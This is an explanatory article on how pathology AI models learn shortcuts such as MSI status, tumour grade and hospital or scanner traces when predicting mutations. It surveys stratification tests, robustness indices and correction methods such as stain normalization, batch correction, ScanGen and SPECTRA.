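If researchers already have a record of a correlate, they can often test for it without new laboratory work. They *stratify* the patients, dividing them into groups that share the recorded property, and measure the model's accuracy within each group.

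In colon cancer, *BRAF* mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair. Murchan and colleagues also predicted MSI from slides. MSI has a partly recognisable appearance. *Targeting BRAF V600E in metastatic colorectal cancer* lists features that tumours with MSI share with *BRAF*-mutated ones, including mucus, poorly organised cells and many immune cells. A model trained to predict *BRAF* mutations could therefore learn to recognise MSI instead.

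The table uses counts from 4,883 German patients, reported by Ekmekciu, Zucha and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring the molecular profile of localized colon cancer*. The last two columns are for hypothetical models. One recognises MSI perfectly and predicts a *BRAF* mutation whenever it finds MSI. The other responds to *BRAF* itself and is right for 80% of mutated tumours and 80% of unmutated ones, whether or not the tumour has MSI.

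| Tumours | *BRAF* mutated | *BRAF* not mutated | AUROC of MSI model | AUROC of *BRAF* model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MSI | 639 | 379 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Without MSI | 312 | 3,553 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| All | 951 | 3,932 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

For a model that only answers yes or no,

AUROC = (1 + a − b)/2,

where a is the share of mutated tumours that it calls mutated and b is the share of unmutated tumours that it calls mutated. For the MSI model, a = 639/951 = 0.672 and b = 379/3,932 = 0.096, which gives 0.79. Within either group it gives every tumour the same answer, so a and b are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. The two models look almost identical until someone stratifies.

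Accuracy alone would hide the problem, because mutations are so rare in tumours without MSI that the MSI model is right for 92% of those tumours.

The 0.79 is higher than the AUROC of 0.728 that Murchan and colleagues obtained for *BRAF* with a real network. Their result hardly changed when they removed the hospital signature, but this does not show that the network detected *BRAF*. Removing the signature would also have had little effect on a network that relied on MSI, because MSI is a property of the tumour, not the hospital.

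The link between *BRAF* and MSI is real biology, but it does not hold for every patient. The same German counts, divided by age, give very different results for the MSI model:

| Age | *BRAF* mutated, with MSI | *BRAF* mutated, without MSI | AUROC of MSI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 3 of 47 (6%) | 13 of 210 (6%) | 0.50 |
| 50 to 70 | 133 of 269 (49%) | 137 of 1,545 (9%) | 0.70 |
| 70 and over | 503 of 702 (72%) | 162 of 2,110 (8%) | 0.83 |

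The likely reason is Lynch syndrome, an inherited fault in DNA repair that causes colon cancer with MSI at a relatively young age. These patients almost never have the usual *BRAF* mutation, V600E. In a clinic that treats mainly young people, the correlation between MSI and *BRAF* would therefore be spurious, even though nothing about the slides had changed. The youngest group includes only 16 patients with a *BRAF* mutation, so its AUROC is uncertain, but Lynch syndrome is an independent reason to expect a weak link.

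The link also varies between populations. *BRAFV600E Mutation and Its Association with Clinicopathological Features of Colorectal Cancer* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies in which 137 of 352 tumours with MSI had the mutation, compared with 127 of 1,371 without MSI. The MSI model's AUROC would be 0.69 for those patients.

Confusing MSI with a *BRAF* mutation could lead to the wrong treatment. Patients with MSI often respond to drugs that block the signals restraining the immune system, while patients with *BRAF* mutations need drugs that block the mutated protein. The MSI model would miss all 312 *BRAF*-mutated tumours without MSI, a third of the total. Ekmekciu and colleagues found that patients with these tumours had the worst prognosis.

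Most teams that predict *BRAF* from slides probably have the records to check for this. *Aligning computational pathology with clinical practice for colorectal cancer* (Baumann, Carreño-Martínez et al., 2025) reviewed 16 such studies, and 14 of them also predicted the DNA-repair status that MSI reflects.

### Accuracy within groups in four cancers

Dawood and colleagues, who found that molecular features often occur together, ran this kind of test on 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Many of the details are in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies.

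They first measured how strongly pairs of features were linked, using the *odds ratio*, where 1 means no link. For the German patients above, the odds ratio for *BRAF* and MSI is (639 × 3,553)/(379 × 312) = 19. They then trained several kinds of model to predict one feature and tested them on groups of patients who had the same status for another. Accuracy for *BRAF* fell substantially when they grouped the patients by MSI, and accuracy for MSI fell when they grouped them by *BRAF*.

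The table shows some of their results for grade. They come from models that used vectors from TITAN, a pathology foundation model. *TP53* is a gene that is lost or damaged in many cancers, and CPTAC is a collection separate from TCGA.

| Prediction | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, within grade |
|---|---|---|
| *TP53*, endometrial cancer, TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| The same, with one model predicting many features | 0.86 | 0.77 (high grade) |
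| *TP53*, endometrial cancer, CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |
| The same, with one model predicting many features | 0.74 | 0.60 (high grade) |
| *TP53*, breast cancer, TCGA | 0.84 | about 0.73 (each grade) |
| Oestrogen receptor, breast cancer, White patients in TCGA | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |

A model that predicts many features at once could in principle learn how they are related and distinguish them. One such model had higher AUROCs than a simpler model across all grades, but its AUROCs fell more within the high-grade group.

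Dawood and colleagues attribute the poor results on CPTAC to a change in the link between grade and mutation. In TCGA, *TP53* mutations were more common in high-grade endometrial tumours, while in CPTAC they were less common there. This could explain much of the fall in AUROC across all grades, but not the fall within the high-grade group, from 0.77 in TCGA to 0.53 in CPTAC. Grade cannot help or hinder a model in ranking tumours that all have a high grade, and AUROC does not depend on how common the mutation is. For another of their models, the AUROC in this group fell from 0.70 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. Unless the high-grade group in CPTAC was so small that chance played a large part, something besides the recorded grade must differ between the collections, perhaps the subtype of the tumours or the way laboratories prepared the slides.

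Researchers can also compare a model with the record alone, as Schuler and Schuler recommend. On certain tasks, the models scored just over 80% and tumour grade alone scored around 75%, according to the University of Warwick's statement about the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026). The statement calls these accuracy scores, but they are probably AUROCs, the measure the researchers used throughout. If so, grade alone gives about five sixths of the models' advantage over guessing. Pathologists already record grade, so the models add little for these tasks.

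This comparison does not show that the models rely on grade. A model could reach 80% by detecting something unrelated to grade, and combining its output with grade should then predict better than either alone. The drops in performance within grades are stronger evidence that the models rely on grade.

Some models predict more accurately than a simple record such as tumour type allows. *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* (2026) describes a model that predicts mutational signatures, the patterns of DNA damage left by different mutational processes. In 19 of 29 tumour types, it identified the main processes more accurately than a program given only the tumour type. The largest gain was in colon cancer, where the overlap between the three predicted signatures and the true top three was 0.30 higher. So the slides added information about individual patients in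 many cancers, though the comparison does not rule out that the model relied on grade or other correlates within each cancer.

### What stratifying can prove

If a model is less accurate within groups that share a recorded property than it is overall, and the difference is too large to be chance, then its overall accuracy depended partly on that property or on something that accompanies it. The signal may still be biological rather than spurious. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes the study's ideal as a model that predicts a biomarker only from its biological effects in tissue, but a high tumor grade may be one of those effects.

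Suppose a *TP53* mutation makes cell nuclei irregular, so that 80% of mutated tumours have irregular nuclei, compared with 30% of the others. A network that detects irregular nuclei has an AUROC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75. Now suppose pathologists give a high grade to exactly those tumours with irregular nuclei. Within each grade, the network gives every tumour the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The network was detecting an effect of the mutation, but pathologists had already recorded that effect as grade. Stratifying by grade would give the same result if the mutation tended to occur in high-grade tumours without causing their appearance.

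The counts by age help decide between these possibilities for *BRAF* and MSI. If *BRAF* mutations by themselves produced the appearance of MSI, the link should not disappear in younger patients. For grade, researchers would need similar evidence that the link changes between populations, or an experiment that alters the gene.

If accuracy does not fall after stratification, this rules out only the recorded properties as the explanation. Among the German tumours without MSI, 32% of those with a *BRAF* mutation had poorly organised cells (grade 3 or 4), compared with 16% of the rest. A model that detected only this difference would have an AUROC of 0.58 in that group. Because this is better than chance, someone who stratified by MSI but had no record of grade might take it as evidence that the model detected *BRAF*.

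A fall in performance in only one group is harder to interpret. Rakaee and colleagues tested EAGLE on patients grouped by genetic ancestry, and its AUROC was 0.68 for Asian patients but above 0.80 for most other groups. *EGFR* mutations were present in 63% of the Asian patients and 25% of patients overall, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising ancestry, just as it can by recognising hospitals that treat different patients. A model that depended on ancestry should do badly within every group, but EAGLE's AUROC was still 0.83 for European patients in a comparison with equal shares of mutated tumours. The lower AUROC for Asian patients may instead be due to tissue that differs from the training slides, or to chance.

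### Small groups and a narrower range of cases

Chance has a larger effect on results from small groups. Only about 95 of the patients in Rakaee and colleagues' American set were Asian, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's AUROC in this group ran from 0.55 to 0.78. In the comparison with equal shares of mutated tumours, the intervals overlapped, at 0.53 to 0.82 for Asian patients and 0.70 to 0.94 for Europeans.

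One referee of the study by Dawood and colleagues raised a related objection, asking whether poor performance might come from having too few training samples in each subcategory. The researchers replied that several kinds of model had shown the same pattern. This does not fully answer the objection, because all the models learned from the same patients and would have had the same shortage of samples.

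The objection is strongest for the breast-cancer result, where the AUROC for *TP53* fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. Dawood and colleagues got the lower figure by training a separate model for each grade, so each model had fewer examples to learn from. When researchers train one model on all patients and only test it within groups, a small group makes the result less certain but does not systematically lower it. A permutation test can then estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference in accuracy as large as the observed one, by randomly reassigning patients to groups many times. Dawood and colleagues used tests of this kind, and they also recommend calculating in advance whether each group will be large enough.

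Testing within a single grade systematically lowers AUROC because the cases vary less. Across all grades, some pairs are easy to rank, such as a very abnormal tumour with the mutation and an orderly one without it. Most of these pairs disappear within a single grade, so even a model that detects a real effect of the mutation may have a lower AUROC. A permutation test does not correct for this, because random groups of the same size keep the full range of cases. A modest fall, such as the one from 0.83 to 0.77 for *TP53*, is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the wrong signal. A fall to 0.5 in a large group would show that the model adds no information beyond the recorded grade in that group.

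The same referee suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. Dawood and colleagues repeated the grade analysis on 717 White patients with breast cancer and found similar falls, which makes race an unlikely explanation. They did not repeat it within single hospitals. The file does not contain the referee's opinion of these replies, because the editor accepted the revised paper after hearing from only one of the three referees, a different one who had liked the paper from the start.

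Larger collections would help, but some combinations are rare in any population. Among the 4,883 German patients, only three were under 50 and had a tumour with both MSI and a *BRAF* mutation. A test of whether a model can recognise *BRAF* mutations in young patients with MSI would have to rely on those three.

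## Whether a model relies on a signal it stores

Stratifying can link a finished classifier's accuracy to a recorded property. A pathology foundation model, however, makes no predictions until someone trains a classifier on its vectors. Evidence that these vectors contain a hospital's traces can support three different claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

- *Storage*: a probe can identify the hospital from the model's vectors.
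- *Similarity*: the hospital affects which images the model treats as alike, because images from the same hospital have vectors that lie close together.
- *Reliance*: predictions made from the vectors change because of the hospital's traces.

Suppose a model describes each tile with two numbers: a tumour number, which is 0 for normal tissue and 1 for tumour, and a hospital number, which is 0 for hospital A and 10 for hospital B. A probe can identify the hospital perfectly from these numbers. The hospital also dominates similarity, because a tumour tile from A is closer to normal tiles from A (distance 1) than to tumour tiles from B (distance 10). But a classifier that uses only the tumour number labels every tile correctly without relying on the hospital. If the hospital number were 0 or 0.1 instead, tumour tiles from the two hospitals would be close together, but a probe could still identify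 the hospital perfectly.

In real models too, how strongly a model stores a signal may not match how much it relies on it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven models on tiles from nine prostate biopsies, all from one hospital. The models identified a tile's biopsy 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. A nearest-neighbour classifier recognised the cancer pattern in 72% to 80% of tiles if it had seen other tiles from the same biopsy, but in only 47% to 60% if it had not. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, identified biopsies most accurately, yet it also had the highest cancer-pattern accuracy on unseen biopsies and the smallest drop in accuracy between seen and unseen ones. Nine biopsies are too few to rank the models reliably, but the result does not support the idea that a model that stores more of a signature must lose more accuracy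 because of it.

### Which images a model treats as alike

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the *robustness index* to measure similarity. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of every tile, meaning the tiles with the closest vectors, and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same diagnosis) / (neighbours from the same hospital),

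adding up both counts over all tiles. The diagnosis in their study was the type of cancer.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses the same name for a different formula. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, built it from four datasets covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and OS counts neighbours with another diagnosis from the same hospital. The formula leaves out neighbours that share both properties or neither, since their closeness says nothing about which property matters more. It also leaves out tiles from the same slide.

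The table applies both formulas to invented counts for three models, each with 50 neighbours.

| Model | Same diagnosis, same hospital | Same diagnosis, other hospital (SO) | Other diagnosis, same hospital (OS) | Neither the same | Original index | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 30/38 = 0.79 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 38/30 = 1.27 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
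| 3 | 40 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 43/47 = 0.91 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

A score of 1 on the original scale, or 0.5 on PathoROB's, means the hospital and the diagnosis are evenly matched. A score of 0.79 therefore means the hospital dominates on the original scale but the diagnosis dominates on PathoROB's. Models 1 and 3 have the same PathoROB index, but model 3 looks better on the original scale because more of its neighbours share both properties.

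De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on 2,000 tiles, covering five types of cancer from five TCGA sources. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier identified the source from these models' vectors with 93% to 99% accuracy.

The index measures the balance between two signals, not the strength of either. Two tiles picked at random from this dataset are as likely to share a cancer type as a source (21% each), so a model that produced useless, random vectors would score about 1, higher than nine of the ten real models. Phikon-v2 had one of the worst balances, yet a linear classifier trained on its vectors was the most accurate at identifying both the cancer type (83%) and the source (99.3%).

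Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 models they tested with PathoROB. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, as Ebbert and Della Corte report, and models pretrained on more data tended to score higher. In the study by de Jong and colleagues, UNI2-h reflected the hospital more strongly than the diagnosis, but its PathoROB score of 0.757 indicates the opposite. The two studies used different tissue and different numbers of neighbours, so their scores are not comparable and these results do not necessarily contradict each other.

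Imperfect recognition of the tissue can by itself lower a PathoROB score below 1, even if the hospital has no influence. For example, a model might ignore the hospital completely in a dataset with two hospitals and two diagnoses in equal numbers. If 90% of a tile's neighbours share its diagnosis, half of those come from the other hospital, so SO is 45% of all neighbours. Half of the remaining 10% come from the same hospital, so OS is 5% and the score is 45/50 = 0.9. With five hospitals, the same model would score 0.97.

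### Tiles that an average hides

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) criticises PathoROB's index for a different reason. The index pools the counts from all tiles, but a tile contributes only if its nearest neighbours include at least one SO or OS neighbour. On the benchmark's Camelyon tiles, where the index uses 11 neighbours, only 10% to 46% of tiles contributed, depending on the model, so each model's score described a different selection of tiles.

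They propose a margin for each individual tile instead:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest SO tiles and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest OS tiles, however far away they are. If d_SO is 0.3 and d_OS is 0.2, the margin is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. The minus sign means that tissue with a different diagnosis from the same hospital lies closer than tissue with the same diagnosis from elsewhere.

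All 20 models had some tiles with a negative margin. The share of tiles with a margin at or below zero ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, 0.20, but 13% of tiles were at or below zero for Virchow2 and 23% for CONCH. A hospital choosing between these two models would want to know whether those tiles come from a particular kind of patient, which neither a median nor a pooled index can show.

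Another comparison in the same study again shows that a good balance does not guarantee accuracy. DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday photographs, had a higher index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology models but recognised tumour less accurately than any of them.

The distances between tiles show how much the hospital can outweigh the diagnosis. In their 2024 study, Kömen and colleagues picked a tumour tile from Camelyon16 and measured its distance to 11,000 others, using four foundation models. Tumour tiles from the other hospital were about as far from it as normal tiles from its own hospital. This result comes from a single reference tile, but it agrees with the negative margins that Grisi and colleagues found in much larger numbers.

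### From similarity to predictions

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, anything that affects similarity can directly change the vote. De Jong and colleagues used such a classifier to trace errors to the hospital. For breast and colon tiles from all five sources, they examined the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer. If the source played no part, about a fifth of those neighbours would come from the tile's own source. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

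Other classifiers can learn to ignore the parts of a vector that reflect the hospital. De Jong and colleagues therefore tested logistic regression, which gives each number in the vector its own weight. It made more errors on the tiles that nearest-neighbour classifiers had often misclassified because of the hospital. This is weaker evidence because some tiles may be hard for any classifier.

Varying the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data is a better test of whether a classifier relies on the hospital signal. Kömen and colleagues did this with 30,000 tiles from Camelyon16's two hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht. They kept the total numbers of tumour and normal tiles equal, but raised the share of tumour among Radboud's tiles from 50% to 67%, 83% and 100%, while Utrecht's share fell by the same amount. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of the link, was 0, 0.33, 0.67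 and 1 for the four training sets. The test set always reversed the link, with only normal tiles from Radboud and only tumour tiles from Utrecht, so a classifier that recognised only the hospital would score 0% whenever V was above 0.

Linear classifiers trained on the models' vectors were more than 90% accurate when the training data was balanced. Accuracy had already dropped significantly at V = 0.67, and at V = 1 it was below 50%, and below 20% for some models. The result at V = 1 is the least surprising, because the training labels fit the hospital as well as they fit the tumour, so the classifier had no basis for choosing between them. At V = 0.67, the classifiers still partly relied on the hospital, even though it predicted the wrong label for a sixth of each hospital's tiles.

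In these experiments, newer models such as Virchow and UNI stored stronger hospital signatures than Ciga, an early model, but their accuracy was slightly higher and more stable at intermediate values of V. They may also encode the tumour more clearly, which would make a classifier less likely to rely on the hospital signature.

Similarity seems to predict reliance better than storage does. Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 models with three datasets, raising V in the training data and measuring how much of its above-chance accuracy each classifier lost. Models with higher median margins kept more of that accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals that had contributed training data and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones, where other differences also affect accuracy. PathoROB's index predicted the losses at the training hospitals about as well.

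The prediction is not reliable for every model. Grisi and colleagues also tested four models that produce one vector for a whole slide, using prostate biopsies from two hospitals. PRISM had a median margin of 0.26 and MOOZY's was slightly negative, but their losses were similar. PRISM lost 7.8% of its above-chance accuracy at familiar hospitals, and MOOZY lost 6.5%.

### When a classifier combines a whole slide

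Pathologists diagnose slides and patients, not tiles, and combining thousands of tiles might conceivably average out a hospital's traces. Carretero and colleagues tested this in the 2026 study that trained classifiers at five levels of V. They used four collections (skin, lymph node, breast and lung), each limited to two hospitals. They summarised each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against V,

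AUCC = Σ ½ (Bₜ + Bₜ₋₁)(Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁),

where Bₜ is the balanced accuracy on the test slides after training at level Vₜ. This is the average height of the curve. The table gives AUCC in per cent for one way of combining tiles. A classifier that only guessed would score 50.

| Model | Trained with text | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | yes | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
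| KEEP | yes | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | no | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | no | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| Kaiko | no | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |
| H-Optimus-1 | no | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |

Accuracy fell in every collection as V rose, so the hospital's traces survived the combination of tiles. It is hard to tell from AUCC how far accuracy fell, because a model that stays at 70% throughout gets the same score, 70, as one that falls steadily from 90% to 50%. KEEP's 54.8 on lymph nodes could mean that it relied on the hospital's traces, or that it was poor at finding small metastases in the first place.

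The method of combining tiles, called *aggregation*, made some difference. The table shows results for ABMIL, which learns a weight for each tile and takes a weighted average. The alternative, TransMIL, first adjusts each tile's vector using the others. ABMIL had the higher average AUCC for five of the six models and scored 1.2 points higher overall. Nearly half of that advantage came from one result, CONCH on lymph nodes, where TransMIL scored 66.2. The two methods also used different learning rates. Aggregation can evidently matter a great deal in a particular case, but the study does not establish that one method is generally safer.

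CONCH and KEEP, which learned from text as well as images, also stored less hospital information in their vectors. They had higher robustness indices than the other four models, and their vectors clustered less by hospital, as measured with a score from *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025). But among encoders for ordinary photographs, the ones trained on captions were the most sensitive to cameras.

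Learning from text therefore does not have a fixed effect on such traces. The effect may depend more on what the text describes. Retaining information about the stain does little to help a network match images to captions about cell shape, whereas the topics of web captions correlate with camera settings. This explanation is speculative and based on only two models. MUSK, another pathology model trained with text, however, scored just 0.366 on PathoROB's Camelyon tiles in the comparison by Grisi and colleagues.

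### Removal as a test of identification

These experiments show that classifiers can rely on a hospital's traces, but not which traces they use. Removing a suspected trace can help identify them. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate after balanced training and 60% accurate after training on correlated data, and researchers suspect the colour of the stain. They equalise the colour and train again on the correlated data. If accuracy returns to 95%, colour was enough to explain the loss. If it only reaches 75%, something the procedure did not remove accounts for the remaining 20 points.

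The classifier may still be using colour if the procedure equalised it imperfectly. It may also have switched to a trace it had previously ignored, so the 15 recovered points do not measure how much colour originally contributed. Equalising colour can also damage the image of the tissue itself, which researchers can check by repeating the balanced training on the equalised images.

Kömen and colleagues applied this test to stain normalization, using the Reinhard and Macenko methods. For most models, a linear probe still identified the hospital in Camelyon16 more than 97% of the time. Distance-based classifiers lost more accuracy in identifying the hospital than linear probes did, so normalization affected the similarity between embeddings more than the information stored in them. Tumour detection improved when V was high, but accuracy remained far below its level after balanced training,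 and at V = 1 it was still worse than guessing. The classifiers were therefore using more than the colour statistics that these two methods equalise.

Batch correction uses a record of each image's hospital to adjust the vectors instead of the image. In PathoROB, Kömen and colleagues found that more robust models and corrections applied after training considerably reduced diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them. Ebbert and Della Corte report that some loss of accuracy between hospitals remained even with stain normalization and batch correction together. Part of the signal is therefore neither average colour nor a difference that the batch correction could capture.

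Carretero and colleagues had less success with ComBat, the method that had hidden the hospital from probes in most of Murchan and colleagues' tests. ComBat lowered AUCC in 34 of 48 combinations of model, aggregation method and collection, and raised it in the other 14. The average change was −0.63 points, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 7.8 points for CONCH on lymph nodes to a loss of 8.5 points for KEEP on breast cancer. Hiding a signature from a probe evidently does not guarantee better predictions.

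One likely reason is that when hospital and disease are correlated, a hospital's average also reflects the disease. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue at either hospital. If 83% of hospital A's slides are tumour and 17% of B's are, the averages are 0.83 and 0.17. A correction that equalises these averages without accounting for diagnosis shifts A's slides down by 0.66 relative to B's. The gap between a tumour slide from A and a normal slide from B then shrinks from 1 to 0.34.

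De Jong and colleagues had predicted this difficulty. They doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence from a trained model without introducing bias, because the directions that represent the hospital are probably not at right angles to those that represent biology. If the angle between a hospital direction and a disease direction is θ, deleting the hospital direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the disease signal, which is 87% at 60 degrees and 50% at 30 degrees.

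A more precise version of the removal test would change one measured property at a time. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate changes in staining towards known, measured targets and record how a model's performance changes, so they can attribute a change in performance to a specific property of the stain. This approach cannot find traces that nobody has thought to simulate.

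### Training on matched images

If two images show the same tissue, researchers can train a model to give them similar vectors without saying what differs between them. ScanGen, the method that Carloni and colleagues designed to reduce variation between scanners, does this with scans of the same slides on six scanners. A small network between the foundation model and the classifier transforms the vectors. Alongside the usual error in predicting *EGFR* mutations, training minimises

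(1 − α) · d(same specimen, different scanners)² + α · max(0, r − d(different specimens, same scanner))²,

where d is the distance between two transformed vectors, r is a minimum distance and α sets the balance. The first term pulls scans of the same specimen together. On its own, it would be satisfied if every image received the same vector, so the second term pushes different specimens apart.

This part of the training used only 54 specimens. On 224 others, variation between scanners fell by 8% for Gigapath, 21% for UNI and 69% for Phikon, and the AUROC for *EGFR* rose slightly with all five foundation models. Training on more types of scanner helped, up to about five. The least helpful combinations most often included two similar scanners from one manufacturer, as expected if the method removes only the kinds of difference present in its training scans. The method cannot remove traces of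 fixation or staining, because every scan in a set shows the same glass slide.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) describes SPECTRA, which extends the idea to staining and adapts the foundation model itself. Its training images come from PLISM, a public collection in which neighbouring sections of 46 types of tissue went through 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. In simplified form, it minimises

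−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between location i under one combination of stain and scanner and location j under another, and τ controls how sharply the formula favours the closest match. The model has to pick out the matching location from 900 candidates. All the candidates share a stain and scanner, so recognising those is no help.

SPECTRA raised PathoROB's index for all seven models tested, by between 0.048 (Virchow2, from 0.861 to 0.909) and 0.366 (Phikon-v2, from 0.470 to 0.836). The accuracy of nearest-neighbour diagnosis hardly changed, so better recognition of tissue does not explain the rise. The gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training. Still, the models learned to ignore stains and scanners using PLISM, which came from a single institution, and their vectors became less dependent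 on the hospital for images from elsewhere. This is good evidence that staining and scanning account for much of what makes images from the same hospital alike.

Performance on other tasks also mostly improved, but on one TCGA classification task, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models may have lost a shortcut, since recognising a TCGA source helps to identify the cancer. Training a model to ignore every difference between neighbouring sections could also suppress real information about the tissue, because the sections do not contain exactly the same cells. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

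Filiot and colleagues obtained similar results in July 2026 by fine-tuning ten foundation models. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, Phikon-v2's vectors had clustered by hospital and not at all by diagnosis. After fine-tuning, they clustered by diagnosis (an adjusted Rand index of 0.67) and hardly by hospital (0.01), even though the fine-tuning used no images from those hospitals. For an older model, Phikon, the diagnosis score on the same tiles rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, and its vectors still clustered mainly by hospital. The paper does not describe the training images or the objective, so we cannot tell what records the method needs.

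Filiot and colleagues also concluded that corrections such as subtracting an average cannot remove the scanner's whole effect on the vectors, because fine-tuning improved the matching of scans from deep inside the network onwards. This evidence is indirect, since they did not try the subtraction. Their two-dimensional plot suggests that subtraction would be enough, because changing the scanner seemed to move all the tiles by roughly the same amount. However, Hou and Huang's finding that the shift depends partly on the slide supports Filiot and colleagues' conclusion more directly.

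No one has run the test that varies V on SPECTRA or the July method, so the evidence for each is limited to similarity and performance on ordinary benchmarks. Grisi and colleagues' correlations make it likely that reliance fell too.

Researchers can also change the training images instead of the model. Filiot and colleagues list MeDi, an image generator guided by metadata, among methods that vary the appearance of tissue during training. In principle, such a generator can supply combinations a collection lacks, such as tumour tiles in the style of a hospital that sent mostly healthy tissue. But it needs a record of every property it is meant to vary. If an unrecorded stain batch always accompanies the diagnosis, the generator may reproduce that link in its new images, much as images from Stable Diffusion seem to reproduce compression traces. Correction with counterfactual images similarly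 depends on outside knowledge, and on Camelyon17 it too closed only part of the gap between groups.

### Removing a signal without naming it

The table compares what these methods require and what they leave behind.

| Method | Records needed | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain normalization | none, only a reference image | differences in overall colour | a signature that probes can read and classifiers can use |
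| Batch correction | hospital of every image | each hospital's typical shift and spread | differences that vary within a hospital or involve combinations of numbers |
| ScanGen | scans of the same slides on several scanners | effects of scanning | 31% to 92% of the variation between scanners, and all effects of preparation |
| SPECTRA | matched tiles across stains and scanners | effects of staining and scanning | traces of other steps, unless they resemble those of stain or scanner |
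| Fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | not published | similarity by hospital | average indices of 0.63 to 0.92 |
| Metadata-guided generation (MeDi) | every property to be varied | in principle, links between those properties and the diagnosis | links with unrecorded properties |

These methods can reduce the influence of a trace in the pixels without anyone having to describe it. Most of them instead use a record that separates images with the trace from comparable images without it. For ScanGen, that record is the scanner, which causes the trace, but the same training would work if the scanners were identified only by number. SPECTRA needs even less information, because its training images do not have to come from the hospitals whose traces it suppresses.

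Another approach uses no records at all. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) train a small addition to a foundation model on images with strong random alterations, and report fewer signs of dataset-specific information. The alterations are a guess at what the unwanted traces look like, so this method may remove a trace that nobody has named if it happens to resemble them. When Stojnić and colleagues suppressed traces of JPEG compression in photographs, information about the camera's manufacturer also decreased.

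Checking that the signal is gone is harder than removing it, because the check needs labels. A team without hospital labels could have trained SPECTRA, but could not have computed the robustness index or known when to stop. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their margin, which cannot detect a confounder that nobody has specified. If a stain batch appears in no record, training might therefore remove its signal or leave it in place, and nobody could tell which.

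SPECTRA lost 5 points on the TCGA task after its training removed something unidentified. Hospital labels could help to show what that was. If the models had been using the hospital as a shortcut, their accuracy should fall much less in a test where each hospital contributes equal numbers of every type of cancer. If it fell just as much, the training had probably removed information about the tissue.
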